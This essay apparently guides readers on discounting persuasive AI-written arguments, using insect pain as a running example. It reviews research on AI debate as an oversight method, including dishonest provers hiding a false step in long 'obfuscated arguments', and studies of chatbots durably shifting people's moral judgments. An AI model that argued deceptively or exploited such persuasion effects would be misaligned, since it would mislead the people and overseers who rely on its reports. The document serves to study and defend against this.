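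Pairs succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the pairs that failed, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B judged solutions by the larger gpt-oss-120B. Without a critic, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge mostly summarized what it had read. A human reader could easily make the same mistake and feel well informed after hearing both sides without having looked anything up.

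Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. All the judges were AI models, and every problem had an answer that a computer could check. They also found that judges who saw only the opening statements did just as well as judges who also saw rebuttals, and in the successful pairs the two reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Critics' mistakes were mostly approvals of incorrect solutions, so an objection from a free critic tends to be more informative than its approval.

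On the programming problems, the researchers also tried replacing the critic with a second AI that proposed and defended its own solution. This did not help. The judge heard more advocacy, but nobody had checked the first solution.

### Arguments too long to check

An opponent may be certain that a case is wrong but unable to show where. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, in which a debater breaks a claim into many smaller ones, only one of which is false. Neither side knows which one it is, so the opponent can only guess. If the AI's case has 40 steps and there is time to examine four, the chance of finding the false one is 10%. Finding nothing wrong then has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.9, which raises the insect reader's probability from 20% to no more than 22%.

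Debate was supposed to make long arguments manageable. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large piece of software. A second AI claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function step by step, the second disputes a single step that relies on a library of existing code, and they end up disagreeing only about which version of the library is in use. A person can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the program, but the method works only if the second AI knows which step to dispute.

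Their remedy, *prover-estimator debate*, no longer requires the critic to find the flaw:

1. The first AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones.
2. The second AI, the estimator, gives a probability for each of them.
3. The prover picks one probability that it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that smaller claim until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge.

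If neither AI can show that a probability is wrong, the estimator wins. This makes it harder for a prover to get away with hiding a false step among many that nobody can verify, because the estimator can give all the steps low probabilities and the prover can't show that any particular one is too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power.

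The price is that some correct arguments lose. An honest prover is sure of winning only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps do not change the conclusion much. A chain of 20 independent steps, all of which must be true, is unstable. If each step is 97% likely, the whole chain is 54% likely, but if each is 90% likely, the chain is only 12% likely. Few people can tell 97% from 90% when judging a claim about insect behavior. (The first preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of the researchers later found and fixed the error.)

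*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator's probabilities with a simpler choice. The critic either shows that the argument is too fragile or picks one of its smaller claims to dispute. In one example, a judge will believe a claim if most of the relevant papers are correct and support it, and an AI says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so at least a sixth of all the papers must be false support, which is at least a quarter of those the AI listed. Each random check of a listed paper therefore has at least a one in four chance of exposing a lie.

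If the AI instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one false paper would overturn it, and a random check may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding that paper. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, the critic can point this out and win. The table shows how the difference affects a reader who wants to know whether insects feel pain, checks papers at random and finds that they all hold up. It assumes that the AI's list would be entirely accurate if insects do feel pain.

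| The AI's claim about 99 papers | Papers checked | Chance of missing every false one | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 support it | 5 | 21% | 54% |
| 66 support it | 10 | 4% | 87% |
| 50 support it | 5 | 90% | 22% |
| 50 support it | 10 | 80% | 24% |

The checks have to be conclusive. If judging a paper means picking out one of several claims within it, the critic has to pick the right claim as well as the right paper. With a 1 in 4 chance at each level, the critic's chance of reaching a false claim is 1 in 16 with two levels and 1 in 64 with three. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it can only ask the human judge for verdicts.

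Both remedies are theorems about idealized debaters. They suggest that someone reading an AI's case should give little weight to an argument that fails if any one of many uncertain steps is wrong, and should ask for one that would survive a few errors.

### Running an exchange at home

1. Write down your current belief. Then paste the first AI's case into a new session with a model from a different developer. Do not say what you think or who wrote it. Ask whether the case is sound, and note the answer before reading the reasons. This is your free critic.
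2. In another new session with the second model, ask for every finding that counts against the conclusion, including any that the case left out. Then ask for the single most damaging flaw, with the exact sentence that contains it.
3. Ask the same model to list the steps that the conclusion depends on and give a probability for each. Have the first AI defend the least probable step in no more words than the objection used.
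4. Stop there and check the disputed points yourself. The AI that speaks last tends to have an advantage, so be as strict with the reply as with the objection.
5. Write down your new belief. If friends are willing to judge the exchange, have them do so separately, and count the more confident ones for more.

Finding a flaw in one side's argument does not make the other side right. The instructions for participants in *Confirmation bias* (2025) point out that since only one of two answers can be correct, at least one of the arguments for them must have a problem, but both may. If the AI arguing for insect pain has invented a study, the reader should discount its case but still ask whether the case against insect pain is any good.

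The most serious failure is a false statement that both AIs accept, because neither will challenge it and the exchange can't reveal it. Two copies of one model will probably share its mistakes. The reader should therefore check at least one fact on which the two sides agree.

Discussion can make a shared mistake worse. Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven AI judges, giving some a true belief about the topic and others a false one. When all seven were copies of the same model, outnumbered judges gave in 16.5% of the time if they were right and 8.6% if they were wrong. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges gave in 11.1% of the time if they were right and 27.8% if they were wrong. The mixed panels also had judges with different invented backgrounds, which may have contributed to the difference.

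Other failures are easier to see. The two AIs may drift toward the same position and word it differently. To prevent this, Carro and colleagues required their debaters to stick to a consistent line. The opponent may also produce thirty small objections and bury the one that matters. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no speaker can drown out another, but an AI that writes pages in seconds can do that to a tired reader. In either case, the reader can start a new session and ask again for the single most damaging flaw. If the reader can't say afterward which specific fact or step changed their mind, they were probably responding to the writing, and should go back to the belief they wrote down at the start.

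## Moral conclusions that no observation can settle

Suppose the AI says that farmed insects can feel pain, then concludes that farming them is wrong. No experiment on crickets could establish that conclusion by itself. A reader could accept everything the AI reports about insects and still disagree about what people owe them.

### Splitting the case into premises

Written out in full, the AI's argument might be:

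1. Farmed insects can feel pain.
2. If they can, farming causes them a great deal of it.
3. People could get the same benefits in a less harmful way.
4. It is wrong to cause animals a great deal of pain for benefits that people could get in a less harmful way.
5. So farming insects is wrong.

Statements 1 to 3 are factual premises, statement 4 is a moral premise, and the step to statement 5 is the inference. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each is conditional on the rows above it being true.

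| Part of the argument | How to check it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed insects can feel pain | Sources, omissions, free verdicts, an opponent | 20% |
| Farming then causes them a great deal of it | The same | 80% |
| People could get the benefits in a less harmful way | The same | 75% |
| Causing that much pain for such benefits is wrong | An opponent, and the two tests at the end of this section | 80% |
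| The conclusion follows | Logic | 100% |

The chance that all the premises are true is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 9.6%. Since the conclusion follows from them, the reader should think it at least 9.6% likely that farming insects is wrong. This is a minimum because insect farming could also be wrong for another reason, such as environmental damage. If new evidence doubled the probability of insect pain to 40%, the minimum would double to 19%, and proof that insects feel pain would raise it only to 48%.

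An AI with weak evidence of pain can change the moral premise instead. It might argue that if there is a one-in-five chance that animals feel pain, it is wrong to treat them in ways that would hurt them badly if they can feel it. The reader already accepts the one-in-five chance, so the argument needs no more evidence about crickets. If the reader gives this new premise a 40% probability, the minimum becomes 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.4, or 24%.

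### What the likelihood ratio can mean

Moral realists think that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone believes about them. For a realist, the likelihood ratio keeps its usual meaning when the claim is that farming insects is wrong. People already give odds on unproved theorems in mathematics, even though it may seem odd to ask what an AI would have written if a mathematical or moral truth had been different. The practical difficulty is that there is no agreed list of moral truths to check the AI's record against.

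People who doubt that there are moral truths can ask a different question: "Would I still accept this conclusion after hearing the best arguments on all sides?" Bayes' rule needs only a claim that is true or false, and "I would still accept it" is such a claim, so the formula is the same:

new odds that I would still accept it = (chance of such a case if I would / chance of such a case if I would not) × old odds

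Suppose the reader thinks it 20% likely that they would end up accepting that farming insects is wrong. To estimate the ratio, they have an AI argue for 20 other moral conclusions they have never considered, and note which cases convince them. They then hear the best replies and, a few weeks later, write down which conclusions they accept. Say they accept ten and reject ten, and the AI's case had convinced them of nine of those they accept and six of those they reject. The ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the 20% to 27%.

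This version of the ratio does not account for whether the conclusion is right. A slave owner, for example, might have heard every argument against slavery and still accepted slavery.

It also has a weakness that the factual question does not, because what an AI writes can change what the reader will accept later but not whether crickets feel pain. If a conversation permanently altered the reader's values, being convinced would predict later acceptance very well, and the ratio would be high only because the persuasion had lasted. The reader should therefore ask what they would have concluded if they had started from the views they held before the conversation and heard both sides fairly. There may be no single answer, since the order of the arguments could affect the conclusion.

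### Experiments on AI and moral judgment

In the trolley problem, a standard case in moral philosophy, one person can be sacrificed to save five from a runaway trolley. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, starting a new conversation each time and changing only the wording. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

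They then showed people one of these answers before asking for their own judgment. In the version where stopping the trolley means pushing a stranger off a bridge, most people agreed with whichever answer they had read. The results cover the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly say afterward who had advised them and what the advice was. Of these, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they said they would have made also leaned toward the advice they had read.

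The effect does not seem to depend on whether the advice includes an argument. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave 1,269 people advice on the same bridge case. When the advice included an argument, 70% of those advised in favor of pushing the stranger approved of it, compared with 27% of those advised against. Without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%.

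These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for "I ended up agreeing with the AI", which the researchers do not calculate. When the AI gave arguments, 70% of people agreed with advice to push and 73% with advice not to, so the ratio is 0.96 if pushing is right and 1.04 if it is wrong. When the AI gave only a recommendation, 77% agreed either way, so the ratio is 1 whichever answer is right. Many of these people would have given the same answer without advice, so the figures don't measure persuasion alone, but their agreement with the AI was still almost no evidence about what is right.

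In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell your uncle a laptop for $200 when someone online will pay $300. In one experiment, 490 people first asked a chatbot other questions, and it gave either useful or ridiculous answers. When one person asked about lazy teammates, the ridiculous chatbot recommended daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant. People trusted the ridiculous chatbot much less, but its later advice on the dilemma changed their judgments about as much as the useful chatbot's did.

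In another experiment, 663 people received advice to take the selfish option. A recommendation with no reasons moved them about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and sensible reasons moved them no further. Absurd reasons, such as a warning that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated, moved them about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues suggest that people check whether moral advice "seems good enough" and follow it if nothing is obviously wrong. Such a check catches most nonsense but probably misses most subtler flaws.

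Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, prepared ChatGPT arguments for both sides of two trolley cases and showed each of 130 people the one that opposed their own view. In the case where pulling a switch diverts the trolley, 32% reversed their judgment, and in the bridge case 37% did. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without reading an argument, so we can't tell how many, if any, would have changed their answers anyway. People who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it.

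The researchers expected more resistance in the bridge case, where people feel a strong aversion to pushing someone, but found no reliable difference. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) did find that decisions based on negative emotions were harder to influence. Because the evidence is mixed, a reader can't count on a strong gut feeling for protection.

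AI can also change how people judge moral questions in general. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason from consequences. After people discussed 20 dilemmas with one version, their judgments shifted toward its way of reasoning. Among the 124 people who came back two weeks later, most of the shift remained.

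In a second experiment, with 274 people, the researchers asked about 11 policies that the chatbots had never discussed, including gun restrictions, abortion freedom and compulsory vaccination. They estimate that the greater attachment to rules made people less willing to vote for each of the 11. They found no similar effect for the chatbot that reasoned from consequences. A long conversation about trolley problems could therefore affect how a reader judges a later argument about insect farming.

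*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports shifts in both directions among the same 53 people, who rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. If someone's rating was below 5, the chatbot argued for a stricter view, and the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4. If it was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, and the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes were still there two weeks later. Because the chatbot always pushed toward the middle, some of the movement could be the usual tendency of extreme answers to become less extreme the second time, though the researchers say further analyses rule this out. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than one that made neutral conversation.

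### Checks that still work

The factual premises are ordinary claims, so all the earlier checks apply to them.

The reader can also test the inference, because whether a conclusion follows doesn't depend on whether the premises are true. One way is to keep the form of the argument and change the subject. "Crickets on farms feel pain, so farming is wrong" has the same form as "Patients at the dentist feel pain, so dentistry is wrong". The conclusion about dentistry doesn't follow, so the argument about crickets must be missing a premise. Asking what would make it valid leads the reader to the moral premise that the AI left unstated. Because logic has right answers, readers can also measure how often they catch bad inferences.

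In *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), graders read an AI's derivation of a specific rule from an abstract moral value and scored from 1 to 4 how well the rule followed. The score is separate from whether the grader accepts the value, because a rule can follow perfectly from a value that the grader rejects.

An opponent can expose premises the reader did not know they were accepting. For example, the argument against insect farming depends on the premise that closing the farms would not lead feed companies to use more fish. It may also depend on the premise that it would be better for a farmed cricket never to have lived than to live briefly with some pain. Once an opponent has pointed out these premises, the reader can decide whether to believe them. But researchers have measured debate's gains in accuracy on factual questions, so the reader can't use those figures to estimate how much debate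 helps in judging a moral premise.

It helps to hide which arguments came from an AI. *A moral Turing test* (2026) found that people agreed less with moral judgments they believed an AI had made, whoever had made them, although participants in the 2022 trolley experiment followed advice about equally whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or a human moral advisor.

### Checks that fail

Measuring how often readers spot flawed arguments requires questions with settled answers. Some moral questions are settled, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, but they are too easy. A reader who spots the flaw in every defense of torture still doesn't know how often they would miss a flaw in an argument about crickets.

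In experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling GPT-4o to be truthful made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. That instruction does not help with the moral premise, because a fact-checker can check claims about the moon landing against evidence but has nothing to check "it is wrong to cause animals pain for small benefits" against.

A model that agrees with people on well-known moral scenarios may not agree with them on a new question, so its usual agreement may be an unreliable substitute for an answer key. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and found that models' ratings then resembled people's significantly less. The size of the drop varied from model to model.

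When an AI chooses its own answer to a moral question, that answer may only reflect how the developer trained it. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and had other AI models sort the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The top two stages, based on abstract principles such as universal rights, made up 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% for human adults. The style of reasoning hardly varied across dilemmas. Some models also gave high-minded reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage better.

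Kasat and colleagues hypothesize that training has taught the models how mature moral reasoning sounds. The stages describe how a model justifies its choice, not whether the choice is right. But if a model would have reached the same verdict whatever the moral truth, then for a realist the verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of that truth. The verdict could still help someone who wants to know what they would accept on reflection. Developers reward answers that people approve of, so the verdict roughly reflects those people's views, and the reader may resemble them.

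The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which models favored inaction in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes". A model with this bias could answer "no" to both "Is farming insects wrong?" and "Is farming insects acceptable?", so it is worth asking both.

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that six chatbots backed a policy about 70% of the time when it was described as existing, and about 34% of the time when the same trade-off was described as new. The description changed the chatbots' verdicts about as much as the truth of a claim changes the verdicts of a source that is right two thirds of the time. Such a source would accept about 67% of true claims and 33% of false ones.

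Having several models discuss the question doesn't solve this. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of models exchanged views for six rounds and became more willing than a single model to approve of breaking a moral norm for the greater good. With no independent way to check the answer, nobody can tell whether the discussion corrected a mistake or introduced one.

### Running the same argument to a conclusion you reject

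The reader can test the moral premise by using it in a parallel argument about something else. If the new argument is valid and leads to a conclusion the reader firmly rejects, the reader must also reject at least one of its premises.

Rose growers spray insecticide. If insects can feel pain, spraying causes a great deal of it, and people could decorate their homes with something else. The AI's moral premise then implies that growing roses this way is wrong.

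Readers can ask how sure they are that rose growers would be doing nothing wrong even if insects felt pain. If they are 90% sure, and treat the facts about roses as certain, they can give the moral premise a probability of at most 10%, not the 80% in the table. With 10%, the argument makes it 1.2% likely, rather than 9.6%, that farming insects is wrong.

The AI may reply that the cases differ in a relevant way, because cricket farmers breed the animals and control their whole lives, while rose growers kill insects that come to eat the plants. The moral premise would then be that it is wrong to *breed* animals into a life of great pain for benefits that people could get in a less harmful way. If the reader gives this narrower premise a probability of 60%, the minimum for the conclusion is 7.2%. But the narrower premise also needs to be tested against a parallel case, and cheap chicken is an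 obvious one. A reader who believes that factory-farmed chickens suffer badly and that people could easily eat something else, yet is sure that farming them is acceptable, can't accept this premise either.

The test works on the other side's arguments as well. An AI defending insect farms might say they are acceptable because nobody has proved that insects feel pain. By the same reasoning, it would have been acceptable for surgeons to operate on newborns without anesthetic until somebody proved that newborns feel pain. Almost everyone will reject that conclusion, so the defense needs a better premise.

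A parallel shows that some of the reader's beliefs conflict, but not which one to give up. Some readers will decide that spraying roses would be wrong after all if insects felt pain. Firmly rejecting a conclusion doesn't show that it is false, since many people once firmly rejected the conclusion that slavery is wrong. It is also better for readers to think of the parallels themselves, because an AI that has taken a side can choose ones that count only against the other side.

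### Asking which premise an opponent would deny

Thoughtful people could reject the argument against insect farming for different reasons. An entomologist might deny that insects feel pain. A cricket farmer might accept that they do, but say that crowding suits crickets and that slaughter is quick. An aid worker might say that some people have no cheaper source of protein. A philosopher might accept all the facts but hold that we have duties only to beings who can make agreements with us.

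The reader should pick the most convincing of these opponents and check how the AI's case answers that person's objection. Suppose the AI cited five studies of insect pain and stated its moral premise in one sentence. The studies address the entomologist's objection but not the philosopher's, because the philosopher never disputed them. If the philosopher's objection worries the reader more, the case gives them no reason to change their view of the moral premise, however convincing it felt.

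The studies can still affect the conclusion by changing the probability of the premise about pain. If they raise it from 20% to 36% and the reader leaves the other probabilities in the table alone, the minimum probability that farming insects is wrong rises from 9.6% to 17%.

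## Deciding how far to move without becoming immune to argument

The insect reader now has four results to combine. The AI's case was compelling. Another model's free verdict was that farmed insects can feel pain. Five randomly chosen citations checked out. Finally, a friend read an exchange between two opposing AIs and sided with the one arguing for pain. If the results are independent, the reader multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn:

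| Result | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | | 20% |
| The case is compelling | 1.06 | 21% |
| A free verdict favors insect pain | 2 | 35% |
| Five citations check out | 1.1 | 37% |
| The friend sides with insect pain | 1.4 | 45% |

The four ratios multiply to about 3.3. A reader who takes the case at face value and gives it a ratio of 8 ends up at 67%. A reader who checks the case would need one more independent result, with a ratio of about 2.5, to get that far.

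The results could also have lowered the reader's belief. If the free verdict had been that insects feel no pain, its ratio would have been 1/2, and the same three other results would have left that belief at 17%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

As with Goldman's two experts, multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one measures what its result adds to the earlier results. Suppose that half the time the friend would side with the free verdict whatever the truth, because both rely on the same studies and overlook the same problems. The friend would then agree with the verdict 79% of the time if insects feel pain and 71% of the time if they don't, so the ratio for the friend's agreement would drop from 1.4 to 1.12.

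If all four results share the same blind spots, the reader should count only the largest ratio, which is 2, and stop at 33%. The right answer is probably between 33% and 45%. For insect pain it is likely to be near 33%, because the AIs and the friend all depend on the same few studies. Even 33% is too high if the ratio for the free verdict should be below 2.

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), illustrates double counting with a large circle printed on the page. Seeing the circle is evidence that it is there. The fact that you see it is also evidence, and might convince someone who can't see the page, but it adds nothing for you. Similarly, if the soldering-iron experiment leads a model to favor the view that insects feel pain, the model's answer adds little for a reader who has already counted that experiment.

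Another mistake is to start from the naive 67% and multiply its odds by the ratios for the three checks, which gives 86%. The naive ratio of 8 already assumes that the facts are right and that nobody has a good reply, so the ratios from checking those assumptions should replace the 8 rather than multiply it.

### When the checks leave you where you started

If the models instead disagree about insect pain and the friend calls the exchange a draw, only the ratios of 1.06 and 1.1 remain, and the reader ends up at 23%. Under Bayes' rule, the reader should stay there, close to the prior, as Alexander does with arguments about ancient history.

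An older tradition instead advises suspending judgment. Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* (translated by Benson Mates, 1996), describes skeptics who can oppose any argument with an equally convincing one, and who then neither affirm nor deny the claim. This is different from giving the claim a probability of 50%, which is itself a position.

The prior is the better fallback when it rests on evidence that the new arguments did not address. The reader's 20% might rest partly on the ants that walk on broken legs. If two AIs argue about crickets and neither wins, the evidence from ants still counts. But if the AIs covered all the evidence behind the 20%, and all the evidence together now looks balanced, the reader no longer has a reason to prefer 20% to 50%. Suspending judgment is then more honest.

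The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) explains that a person suspends judgment, in the skeptical sense, only after considering arguments on both sides. Someone who has rejected one bad argument that insects feel pain, and has never looked at the arguments that they don't, has no opinion but has not suspended judgment. Skeptics of this kind also keep investigating.

When Sextus Empiricus meets an argument he can't refute, he replies that the argument for his opponent's doctrine was already sound before the school's founder was born, though nobody had yet seen that it was. A sound argument for the opposite view may likewise exist now, unnoticed, so he withholds assent. Machuca points out in *The Pyrrhonian Argument from Possible Disagreement* (2011) that this seems to make the search for truth hopeless, although Pyrrhonian skeptics like Sextus say they are still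 searching.

A reader can reply to any argument, even a correct one, that a refutation may exist but hasn't been found yet, so the strength of this reply has to depend on how hard people have already looked. It is weak against an argument that specialists have tried to refute for a century, and much stronger against one that an AI wrote an hour ago for a single reader.

AI also makes it easy to produce opposing arguments. A reader who suspended judgment whenever two opposing arguments felt equally convincing might soon have no opinion on whether the moon landings happened. Two arguments can be equally persuasive even when the evidence for one conclusion is much stronger, as the experiments on conspiracy theories showed.

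### The charge that discounting is an excuse

Anyone who learns to discount AI arguments also learns how to dismiss an unwelcome one. They can say that the AI could have argued the opposite, that it picked its facts, or that a refutation may turn up later. They can give these replies to nearly every argument an AI makes, whether or not its conclusion is true. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* calls this kind of excuse a "Fully General Counterargument".

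The prior may be skewed too, because selected arguments helped to form it. Suppose the reader was once at 50% on insect pain and dropped to 20% after reading an article against it, which implies a ratio of 4 against insect pain. If the article's author had picked three convenient findings from ten, which gave a ratio of only 1.4 in the coin example, the reader should have dropped only to 42%. The four results in the table would then take them to 70% instead of 45%.

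A reader who discounts only new arguments favors whichever side reached them first. In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) worries that persuasive AI may let a few powerful actors dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people use to discuss important issues. Many people's priors would then lean the same way, and discounting new arguments would help keep them there.

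The remedy is to examine the prior as critically as any other case. The reader can write down the main reasons for the 20%, note where each came from, and ask how much weight each would deserve if an AI had supplied it. Hearing the other side also helps. Yudkowsky remarks that in a way nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes, after which they know it is solid.

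### Fantl's defense of dismissing some arguments

Fantl thinks it is sometimes right to dismiss an argument you can't fault. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" if you have spent time on it, find each step compelling and can't say what is wrong with it. Many people are in this position with the ancient philosopher Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, and they still know that things move. A murderer who learns that somebody else's fingerprints are on the weapon still knows who did it, even with no idea how they got there.

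Fantl extends this to controversial subjects, such as vaccines and global warming. If you have strong support for a belief and meet an argument against it that you can't answer, either the belief is wrong or a clever person has devised a misleading argument. He says the second happens to him all the time.

His most surprising conclusion is that knowing less about a subject can help someone keep the knowledge they have. Suppose, with invented figures, that an amateur and an expert are both 95% sure that a claim is false. If the claim is true, an AI's case for it will look flawless to each of them 95% of the time. If the claim is false, the case will look flawless to the amateur 90% of the time but to the expert only 20% of the time. When neither finds a flaw, the amateur should still be 94.7% sure that the claim is false, but the expert should be only 80% sure.

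The strongest criticism comes from a review of Fantl's *The Limitations of the Open Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The reviewer argues that an amateur, such as a beginner in climate science, who could easily fall for arguments against their view could just as easily have fallen for the arguments that produced it. Fantl answers that people may understand the evidence for their own view but not the methods used against it. The reviewer replies that such people have no reason to think the part they understand is representative of all the evidence, and should suspend judgment.

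The reviewer also imagines a novice and an expert who know the same thing and find the same counterargument flawless. The expert has more reason to be surprised by this and so may lose the knowledge. On Fantl's view, the novice apparently keeps the knowledge, even after seeing the expert give up.

In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl (2024) answers a similar objection from another critic. He says that a novice who learns that an expert couldn't find the flaw has new evidence and may lose the knowledge too. This answers the example, but it also supports the reviewer's claim that a novice's confidence should depend on how experts assess the argument. Fantl still maintains that amateurs can have very strong support for some beliefs, such as that the earth revolves around the sun.

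Fantl and the reviewer also disagree about whether to listen at all. Fantl argues that if you know an argument is misleading, you shouldn't be willing to let it lower your confidence. The reviewer objects that this rewards people who acquire knowledge and then avoid challenges to it. For example, someone who knows that Washington was the first US president should apparently change the channel on hearing that historians are about to deny it on television.

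Bayes' rule gives readers no reason to avoid an AI's arguments if they discount them correctly. Such readers can't expect the arguments to move them in the wrong direction on average, so they lose only time by listening. People who know they don't discount correctly have a better reason to avoid the arguments, and some of the study participants whom an AI persuaded of conspiracy theories might have been better off doing so.

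Fantl admits that people can misuse his rule by thinking they know something when they don't. He compares his rule to the rule that an empty gun is safe to fire, which is true but dangerous to anyone who wrongly thinks the gun is empty. His book does not explain how to tell when you know, so it can't help two people who are equally certain of opposite things.

Stoutenburg, reviewing *The Limitations of the Open Mind* in The Philosophical Quarterly, thinks the book leaves us to choose between dogmatism and skepticism about ordinary controversial claims. Probabilities offer a middle course. The amateur who goes from 95% to 94.7% has barely moved, but has given the argument some weight and can do the same for the next one. Fantl's defense doesn't help the insect reader anyway, because someone who is 80% sure that farmed insects can't feel pain doesn't know that they can't.

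### Treating welcome and unwelcome cases alike

Discounting becomes an excuse when people do it selectively. Suppose the reader hopes that insects feel nothing, but thinks there is a 20% chance that they feel something. The reader then hears two equally good AI cases, one for each side. If they give the unwelcome case a likelihood ratio of 1.06 and the welcome one a ratio of 8, their estimate falls to 3%. Using the same ratio for both would have left it at 20%.

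The reader should therefore choose a ratio for the AI's cases before knowing which side it will argue, and use that ratio for both sides unless a test shows a difference. They should be just as careful about the flaws they find. Fantl notes that people tend to find fault with arguments against their views even when those arguments are sound. If a reader objects to nearly every unwelcome case, one more objection is hardly evidence that the case is bad.

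It also helps to choose the checks in advance. In the earlier example of an opponent, which used invented figures, a single AI critic convinces the reader of a flaw in 60% of unsound cases and 10% of sound ones. If the reader plans to consult one critic and it succeeds, belief in insect pain falls from 20% to 4%. But a reader who dislikes the conclusion might keep opening new sessions until a critic succeeds. Among ten independent critics, at least one will succeed against 65% of sound cases and nearly all unsound ones. That success should lower belief only to 14%, so a reader who treats it as the result of a single check will lower it much too far.

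Before the AI says anything, the reader can write down:

1. their current belief and the main reasons for it;
2. which checks they will run, and how many times;
3. which results would raise their belief and which would lower it;
4. when they will stop.

If no result on the third line would raise their belief, they have already decided to ignore the argument. They should also write down every result, including those from checks they later wish they hadn't run.

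### What ignoring a true argument costs

Whether to act on a claim depends on the stakes as well as on how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose a cricket farmer has gone through the same steps as the reader. A quicker method of slaughter would cost £3,000 a year (the figures here are invented). If crickets feel pain, the farmer would consider it worth £10,000 a year to prevent the pain the current method causes. Switching makes sense if crickets are more than 30% likely to feel pain (3,000/10,000).

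The farmer should keep the current method if the probability that crickets feel pain is 20%, and switch if it is 33% or 45%. A farmer who ignores every AI argument stays at 20% and saves £3,000 a year. If crickets do feel pain, the current method also causes pain valued at £10,000 a year, for a net loss of £7,000.

Suppose there are 100 decisions like this one and the claim is true in 45 of them. Always switching would cost £300,000, while never switching would allow £450,000 worth of harm. Being immune to argument would therefore cost an average of £1,500 more per decision than always switching. If the claim were true in 33% of the decisions, the average difference would be about £330.

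Believing too readily can also lead to a bad decision. If the new method cost £6,000, switching would make sense only if the probability were above 60%. A farmer who took the AI's case at face value would put it at 67% and switch. If the true probability is 45%, that farmer would be spending £6,000 to prevent an expected £4,500 worth of pain.

A 45% belief in a conclusion can be enough to justify a cheap precaution but not an expensive one. Deciding against the expensive one is no reason to lower the 45%, because that estimate may matter again when the price changes.

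Someone who suspends judgment still has to choose what to do. Sextus Empiricus says that skeptics live by their natural faculties, their feelings, the laws and customs of their country, and the skills they have learned. If the farmer followed custom, that would probably mean keeping the old method, as someone certain that crickets feel nothing would.

### Waiting when you can't undo the act

In 1927, the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization in *Buck v. Bell*. Only one justice dissented, and he gave no reasons. In a comment on Alexander's essay, a law student who had researched the history of eugenics wrote that virtually everyone involved had very convincing arguments for it. Later generations could reject those arguments, but they couldn't restore the victims' ability to have children.

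An expected benefit greater than the cost isn't enough to justify taking an irreversible step now, because waiting may bring better evidence. Suppose the farmer could close the farm for good at a cost of £100,000. If crickets feel pain, closing would prevent £10,000 worth of it a year for 30 years, or £300,000 in all. With a 45% chance that they do, closing now has an expected benefit of £135,000, which is £35,000 more than it costs.

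Now suppose an experiment due in a year will settle the question. If the farmer waits, there is a 45% chance the experiment will show that crickets feel pain, and the farmer will then close the farm with 29 years of benefit still to come. Otherwise, the farmer will learn that they don't and keep the farm. The expected value of waiting is 0.45 × (£290,000 − £100,000), or £85,500. That is about £50,000 better than closing now, even though waiting allows another year of possible pain.

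If no new evidence is coming, waiting only adds to the harm, and nobody can undo the pain of crickets that die in the meantime. The farmer should therefore set a date for the final decision, and can use the quicker slaughter method until then.

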